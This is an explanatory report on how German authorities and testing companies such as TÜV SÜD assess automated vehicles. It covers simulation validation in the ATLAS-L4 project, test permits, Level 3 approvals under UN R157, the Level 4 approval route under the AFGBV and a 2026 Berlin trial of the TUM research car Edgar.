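Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, called the shift to simulation "inevitable" because road tests take so much time and money. A technical service then has to judge the simulator as well as the vehicle. The EU regulation includes a credibility assessment for this purpose, and manufacturers have to give the technical service a simulation handbook that documents their process.

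TÜV SÜD tried out the assessment on the Wies'n Shuttle, a TUM research project that drove passengers around Munich's Oktoberfest in 2024. The company prepared checklists from the regulation, reviewed the university's documents and held a workshop with the developers. TÜV SÜD's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, its report to the funding ministry, explains that there was no full handbook because nobody was seeking type approval. The company therefore assessed only whether the approach could meet the requirements with more work, and made no finding of conformity.

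ATLAS-L4 compared simulation with real driving. *Gemeinsamer Schlussbericht* (Anderle, Lippert and colleagues, 2025), the project's joint final report, describes tests of MAN's trajectory planner, the software that decides where the truck will drive over the next few seconds. The partners had intended to test the whole demonstration truck, but its development was running late. MAN and TÜV SÜD drove three manoeuvres at a proving ground in Penzing, Bavaria, in July 2024. In the first, a car cut in from the left and braked. In the second, the vehicle in front pulled out to the left, and in the third, the truck followed another vehicle. The team repeated selected tests in February 2025. TÜV SÜD set up and ran the measuring equipment, and states in its own final report that it took no part in developing the driving functions.

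BTC then rebuilt each run in a simulator with the same planner and a model of the truck. Software brought the two vehicles to the same starting gap as in the real test and handed control of the truck to the planner. From then on, the simulated car followed its recorded path exactly, so any difference had to come from the truck. BTC compared the truck's speed and the distance between the bumpers, using the root-mean-square error:

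RMSE = √( Σ(simulated value − real value)² / *n* )

where *n* is the number of measurements. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out and gives large errors more weight. Even so, an average can hide a brief but serious error. If the simulated gap is wrong by 1 metre for nine seconds and by 10 metres for one second, the RMSE is 3.3 metres, and that one second may be the moment when the truck has to brake.

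The curves from the simulator and the proving ground had a similar shape, so BTC concluded that it had connected the planner correctly. But both reports state that the RMSE comparison revealed differences that were probably relevant, and suggest that the settings of the simulation and the planner caused them. They show the errors in charts without listing the values, and they set no limit for an acceptable error. The comparison therefore didn't establish that the simulator was accurate enough.

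TÜV SÜD's press release on ATLAS-L4 describes the company's task as "validation of the simulation". But Anderle and colleagues explain in a footnote that they only checked the simulation for plausibility, because the tools were prototypes and there were few tests. They expect a real validation for series production to cost more than ten times the project's total budget of 59.1 million euros.

The same caution applies to the project's search for weaknesses. BTC deliberately built a flaw into the test object, and the search found it after 179 simulations. Without the flaw, the search found no weakness, and a statistical method gave a probability of about 1 in 10 million that one remained in the cut-in scenario. That figure covers one logical scenario in a simulator that still differed from the real truck, and it is not the probability of an accident on the road.

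### Simulated cameras, radar and lidar

A simulator that accurately reproduces a truck's motion may still be unsuitable for testing its perception. Motion depends on measurable quantities such as mass, tyre grip and braking force. To test perception, the simulator also needs to reproduce what affects the sensors. Glare, dirt on the lens and the texture of a jacket affect camera images, guardrails reflect radar signals, and spray can scatter lidar pulses. A neural network may react to details in a synthetic image that a person wouldn't notice, so it isn't enough for the image to look realistic.

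ATLAS-L4 avoided this problem by assuming ideal sensors. The simulated planner always received the other vehicle's true position, which is reasonable in a test of the planner alone. The project also left weather and roadworks for later. In a simulator of this kind, changing the droplet size in the traffic-jam scenario from 20 to 100 micrometres would make no difference, although on the road it might affect what a camera or lidar detects. The system could then pass millions of simulated rain scenes that never tested how it performs in rain. More generally, Neurohr and colleagues point out that a search can find only the dangers that its parameters describe and its simulator computes correctly.

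To validate simulated sensor data, engineers can record a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and run the same perception software on both versions. They then compare the software's errors, checking whether it misses the same pedestrian in both versions and first detects the traffic jam at the same distance. They have to repeat this in rain, at night and in low sun, since a good match on a clear day doesn't show that the simulation is accurate in those conditions. The work on SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 helps them decide which conditions matter. Where the simulator doesn't match the real scene, they need evidence from real recordings or real driving.

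### Unknown scenarios and known tests

Unknown scenarios remain a problem even with an accurate simulator. Experts overlook some scenarios, and recorded data contain only what happened during recording. Neurohr and colleagues add that even a complete list of scenarios wouldn't stay complete, because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and people may drive differently around automated cars. Road drives before launch find some of the missing scenarios. The rest emerge after the vehicles are in use, so the manufacturer has to keep monitoring them and updating the list and the software.

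The opposite problem arises when manufacturers know the tests too well. Riedmaier and colleagues warn that a small set of standard scenarios would lead developers to optimise for them, and the results might then be a poor guide to ordinary driving. Carmakers did something similar with emissions tests. An assessor can respond by choosing cases that the manufacturer doesn't know in advance, and Ponn's methods are well suited to this.

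Hidden tests have drawbacks too. Manufacturers who face different tests can't easily compare their results, and a manufacturer that fails will want to know why, but explaining the failure reveals the test. Ponn also expected approval to become more closely integrated with development, which makes secrecy harder. An assessor that advises on requirements from the earliest phase, as TÜV SÜD offers to do, will have to keep its final test cases from the developers it works with.

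### Evidence after launch

Passing many scenarios doesn't show how safe a system is overall. To measure that, engineers need to find out how often each scenario occurs on the road and how likely an accident is when it does, and then add up the risks. Riedmaier and colleagues consider this step one of the main challenges of the approach. Steininger conceded that nobody can provide valid statistical proof of a system's safety before launch, and that it also has to be demonstrated in the field.

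Even a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 10,000 km a year with the system switched on, would need about six years to cover 6.14 billion km, and the software would change several times in that period. Less serious collisions and near misses would give earlier warning, although they are an imperfect guide to fatal accidents. During monitoring, other road users would also bear some of the risk.

The survey discusses two ways to reduce that risk. In shadow mode, the driving software runs in ordinary cars without controlling them, and engineers examine what it would have done. This exposes nobody to its mistakes, but it can't show how other drivers would have responded to the software, because they are reacting to the human at the wheel. The other way is to start on a short stretch of road in good visibility, with a safety driver, and extend the conditions step by step. Riedmaier and colleagues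 think this is promising for Level 4 vehicles in a limited part of a city, where engineers can test a large share of what the vehicle will encounter. TUM's test car Edgar, which served as the Wies'n Shuttle, also drove through Berlin in June 2026 to try out a new TÜV test method, according to All About Industries.

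## Test permits and approvals for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles

An automated vehicle can get onto German roads in three ways. A developer can obtain a permit to test an unfinished system, a carmaker can obtain type approval for a Level 3 system, or a manufacturer and an operator can have a Level 4 vehicle approved for particular roads. TÜV SÜD's publicly known cases are all test permits, the route in which outside assessors now have the smallest role under German law.

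### Test permits

State authorities used to issue test permits for automated vehicles under Germany's general vehicle licensing rules, the StVZO. According to the KBA's *Testing approval*, the AFGBV transferred this task to the KBA, which decides on applications from vehicle owners. The ordinance came into force in July 2022.

In its best-known case, which predates the change, TÜV SÜD recommended in 2020 that the authorities let Mobileye test its automated cars on public roads. Mobileye had submitted a hazard analysis, its safety concepts and evidence that the cars could drive safely in traffic, and the cars went through a series of safety tests. The permit covered all of Germany, including cities and the Autobahn at up to 130 km/h, with a safety operator in the car.

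The evidence on mixing with traffic relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's mathematical model of safe driving. The model calculates the distance a car must keep, based on assumptions about reaction times and braking. If the car ahead can brake harder than the model assumes, the distance is too short, so an assessor has to check the assumptions as well as the calculations. Mobileye doesn't explain how TÜV SÜD did this.

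On 3 January 2023, Mobileye announced another recommendation from TÜV SÜD, for electric NIO ES8 cars (Mobileye, 2023). The cars had 13 cameras and a separate perception system that used radar and lidar, so they could still detect their surroundings if low sun dazzled the cameras. A safety driver was to stay behind the wheel until Mobileye had every approval it needed to run the cars without one.

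TÜV SÜD calls this assessment "AV-Permit", a confusing name because the assessment leads only to a recommendation and an authority issues the actual permit. In the 2023 announcement, Mobileye uses "permit" for both. By then, the KBA had been responsible for test permits for six months, but Mobileye doesn't name the authority that acted on the recommendation or the law it applied.

Section 16 of the AFGBV now governs test permits. It does not provide for an assessment by technical services, as Herde complained in 2025. However, his TÜV SÜD slides list "Experimental approval (AFGBV)" among the services the company supports. TÜV SÜD can therefore help an applicant prepare, but the KBA doesn't need its report.

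According to the *Leitfaden für Erprobungsgenehmigungen für automatisierte und autonome Fahrzeuge* (2025), a guide from the German engineers' association (VDI) and the TÜV association (TÜV-Verband), an application consists largely of a development concept. The applicant describes the driving function, its ODD, the test area and every change to the original vehicle, provides a test plan, and explains how the vehicle will stay safe as engineers modify it. The safety concept deals mainly with what the safety driver has to do, what information the driver receives, and how the driver can override the system or switch it off.

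The best argument for leaving out an independent assessment is that a trained safety driver can brake at any moment, which protects other road users even if the software is poor. But at 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres in every second that a bored driver takes to notice a mistake, so Herde's objection has some merit. It would have more if driverless tests were allowed. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, calls for the law to permit them explicitly, because developers can learn some things only when nobody responsible is in the vehicle.

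The most recent known case fits Herde's description. Momenta (2026), a Chinese developer, announced on 29 July that the KBA had given it a Level 4 test permit for the whole country. Lawmakers had last amended the AFGBV in May. Momenta's announcement credits the KBA, but neither it nor AEE Mobility's *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA* mentions a technical service. A company can leave an assessor out of its press release, so someone other than the KBA may have examined the cars, but there is no public evidence that TÜV SÜD did.

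Companies also use test permits as publicity. Mobileye (2026) reported in September, citing KBA data, that vehicles with its system made up more than 60 percent of those authorised for Level 4 testing in Germany. Elsewhere, the same post gives the figure as 60 percent of all permits, which is a different quantity if one permit covers several vehicles. Both figures measure how widely developers are testing the system, but not how well it drives.

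### Level 3 approvals under UN R157

To sell a Level 3 system, a manufacturer must show that the system meets UN R157. The original version limited such systems to 60 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The later version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. Both versions require the system to keep the vehicle in its lane, maintain a safe distance, monitor whether the driver is available and record events such as requests to take over.

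If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then brakes to a stop at no more than 4 m/s². From the start of the request to standstill, it covers about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 350 metres at 95 km/h. A higher speed limit therefore requires the car to drive safely without help over a longer distance.

The regulation also defines which collisions the system has to prevent. When a slower car cuts in, the original version requires the system to avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than

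*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. This corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 30 km/h, the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The rule assumes that the other car keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. With a smaller gap, a collision doesn't in itself mean that the system has failed.

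The technical service audits the manufacturer's safety concept and carries out or witnesses track tests. The system has to keep its lane, follow a car that brakes, respond to one that cuts in, and stop for an obstacle such as a stationary car or a pedestrian. In another test, the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. The technical service chooses the exact speeds and distances and also observes the system in real traffic.

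Only two Level 3 systems have been prominent in Germany. The KBA approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021. Mercedes-Benz's *First internationally valid system approval* (2021) describes a system for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, with duplicate steering, brakes and power supply. Drivers in other countries that apply the regulation could use it only if national traffic law allowed them to look away from the road.

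TÜV Rheinland, not TÜV SÜD, says it carried out the tests for that approval. Its *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) reports that the company also tested the faster version, which the KBA approved in December 2024. Its engineers analysed the system, drove it on test tracks and public roads, and wrote a report of almost 150 pages for the KBA. The work covered functional safety, cybersecurity, data protection, and hazard and risk analyses. According to TÜV Rheinland, the conditions for switching the system on include being in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle and a temperature above 4 °C.

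Mercedes-Benz's *Support speed of up to 95 km/h on German motorways* (2024) describes this extension as a software update that needed no new vehicle parts. It still required another round of tests, because new software can change how an approved car behaves.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 also worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways, including in the dark. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* doesn't mention who assessed the system. There appears to be no public documentation of a Level 3 approval that TÜV SÜD assessed.

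Both carmakers have since given up on their systems, at least for now. In early 2026 they announced that they would drop Level 3 because it cost too much and too few buyers wanted it, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. TÜV SÜD's designation for UN R157 therefore covers a market that has lost its two main German carmakers.

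### Approving a Level 4 vehicle in Germany

The 2021 Level 4 law and the AFGBV divide approval among three levels of government. Authorities and inspectors keep checking the vehicle once it is in operation.

| Stage | Applicant | Authority | Possible work for a testing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Manufacturer | KBA | Checks on behalf of the KBA |
| Operating area | Registered keeper | State authority, or the federal motorway company for motorways | Report on whether the roads suit the vehicle |
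| Registration | Registered keeper | Local registration office | – |
| Operation | – | KBA, for market surveillance | Inspection every six months |

According to KBA's *National type approval for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, the manufacturer needs an initial assessment that includes a special module on fully automated driving before it applies for the vehicle approval. It then submits its safety and cybersecurity concepts, an operating manual, a functional description and a catalogue of test scenarios. It must also provide evidence that the vehicle can handle environmental conditions that may occur in the operating area but that testers cannot reproduce, which might include low sun at a particular angle. The manufacturer also has to declare that the vehicle will still meet the requirements as its parts age.

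The ordinance requires the vehicle to detect people, animals and objects around it, predict what they will do, weigh the risks and choose a suitable manoeuvre. When predicting, it must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². At 50 km/h, a car in front could then stop in less than 10 metres. An automated vehicle that needs 23 metres to stop, like the one in the hidden-cyclist example, therefore has to stay at least 13 metres behind, which an assessor can check on the road.

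The KBA involves the Federal Office for Information Security in checking the cybersecurity concept. The manufacturer must provide a vehicle free of charge so that the KBA can check whether the documented measures are implemented in it. TÜV SÜD's Level 4 designation would matter if the KBA delegated these examinations to TÜV SÜD.

One condition for approval is that operating the vehicle must not endanger life or limb, which no vehicle could meet if the condition were taken literally. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr worded the condition for the operating area more practically, requiring that the vehicle not put people at significantly greater risk than ordinary local traffic does. The assessor must still work out how risky the local traffic is, which is difficult for a few streets with hardly any serious accidents on record.

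The vehicle's registered keeper, for example a bus company, applies for approval of the operating area. The application includes a digital map of the roads and a description of what the vehicle will do there. The keeper must also prove that somebody can switch off the driving function or authorise a manoeuvre at any time, anywhere in the area. The legal term for this role is technical supervision. If the supervisor works remotely, a short stretch without mobile reception could make a route unsuitable, even if the vehicle drives well on it.

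The state authority then compares the roads with the capabilities recorded in the vehicle's approval. TÜV Rheinland (2026) offers assessments of operating areas. In several pilot projects, it has used road data to do part of the work digitally, so its expert doesn't have to visit every street. This makes it feasible to assess a whole city if the data are up to date.

Bitkom wants keepers to be exempt from giving the state authority safety evidence that the KBA has already checked. That seems reasonable for the design of the brakes, which is the same everywhere, but less convincing for anything that depends on location. For example, even if the KBA has confirmed that a vehicle can drive through tunnels, somebody still has to assess the particular tunnel.

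After registration, any change to the vehicle, presumably including new driving software, needs the KBA's permission before use. During market surveillance, the KBA can demand access to software and algorithms. It must withdraw the approval if the manufacturer has withheld essential data. TÜV-Verband's *Entwurf eines Leitfadens für die §29 StVZO-Untersuchung für autonome Fahrzeuge nach AFGBV* (2024) adds that the vehicles need a roadworthiness inspection every six months, which testing organisations carry out to the manufacturer's specifications. These inspections could become steadier work for TÜV SÜD than the approvals.

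In 2025, Herde also criticized parts of the procedure other than test permits. The rules suit public transport and logistics fleets, but he considered some of them hardly feasible for private customers. A family that bought a Level 4 car would have to arrange its own technical supervision and apply for an operating area. He also said that some steps in approving operating areas were unclear, and that German and international law overlapped on how driving skills are tested. Developers of delivery robots sometimes faced a "referral to nowhere", with no authority taking responsibility. The rules also excluded remotely controlled driving, but that gap had narrowed that summer when the government passed a separate ordinance on it.

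### The European alternative

A manufacturer can instead have its vehicle approved under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which makes the approval valid throughout the EU, but it still has to apply to an authority such as the KBA. TÜV SÜD's recommendation for Mobileye in March 2026 concerned the safety management system. The KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists the certificate for this system as only one of the preconditions.

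A vehicle with an EU approval still needs permission from the local authorities. Herde's diagram of the German process shows the operating area as the next stage whether the vehicle has a German or an EU approval. The number of vehicles is also limited. In late May 2026, after that year's amendment on suppliers and service providers, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages still gave the limit as small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. The Commission had justified the limit partly by the small number of vehicles available.

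Differing rules outside the EU are a bigger obstacle for manufacturers. The research service found that studies and companies mostly attributed slow sales to the lack of internationally harmonised rules, because a system that is legal in only a few countries is hard to sell at a profit. When Herde gave his talk, a UN working group was drafting a regulation on automated driving. Such a regulation could give Level 4 systems the same kind of mutual recognition that UN R157 gives Level 3 systems, although each country would still decide where driverless vehicles may operate.

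### Existing Level 4 approvals

No Level 4 car had received approval for German roads by 11 June 2026, although the legal route had been open for almost four years, according to Express' *Jetzt kommt der „Gamechanger“* (2026), a news article based on an agency report. That may have changed since, because some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during 2026, but Momenta's July permit and Mobileye's September figures both concern tests.

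Driverless parking is a partial exception, though a car park is a much simpler environment than a city street. TÜV Rheinland, again the testing company, says it helped bring about the approval of an automated parking service at Stuttgart airport, which it describes as the first SAE Level 4 approval in the world. Drivers use a smartphone app to send the car off to park. There is no public record of a Level 4 approval for which TÜV SÜD wrote the report.

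### The Berlin trial

The testing companies had no approvals to learn from, so they planned to simulate one. The KBA, the state of Baden-Württemberg and several industry associations had already simulated the approval of an operating area, but without a test drive because they had no vehicle. TÜV-Verband's *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026), a letter of 15 April with slides, sets out a plan to include the test drive. TUM would act as the vehicle's keeper and apply for a fictitious operating area in Berlin for its research car Edgar. The Berlin transport department would act as the authority, and members of the TÜV association would be the inspectors.

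In June, Edgar drove the route of about 5 kilometres from the Federal Ministry of Transport to the Radialsystem arts centre three times. TUM had planned to map the route in April. Technicians fitted the car with measuring equipment, and three TÜV teams rode along and judged the driving independently of one another. They based the driving tasks on official guidelines for approving operating areas. The organisers had also planned to draw on a KBA working group's research into scenario-based testing.

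According to All About Industries, the TÜV association reported that Edgar drove safely and reliably and that the method was practical. The scores and pass marks do not appear to be public. It would be especially useful to know how closely the three teams agreed, since a method whose results depend on the inspector would be a poor basis for an approval.

The drive can show whether Edgar recognises the traffic lights and handles the junctions on this route, but about 15 kilometres is too short to show how often a car makes mistakes. Even a very bad vehicle, averaging one serious error every 100 kilometres, would have an 86% chance of completing the trial without one.

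The car, Edgar, ran on an ordinary test permit with a safety driver and was not approved for driverless operation, although the Express article's headline refers to a "green light" from the TÜV. Edgar had no technical supervision, so the organisers left it out of the trial. A regular Level 4 approval would require it.

TÜV SÜD's role is unclear because the TÜV association doesn't say which companies supplied the three teams. TÜV SÜD belongs to the association, and the slides credit material from a TÜV SÜD conference. It had also assessed the simulation approach for the same car, Edgar, when it was the Wies'n Shuttle.

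The association also used the results to ask that inspectors get more access to vehicle data. It has a commercial interest in this, but the request makes sense. An inspector in the passenger seat can see that a car stopped for a cyclist, but needs the data to tell whether it recognised the cyclist or braked for something else.
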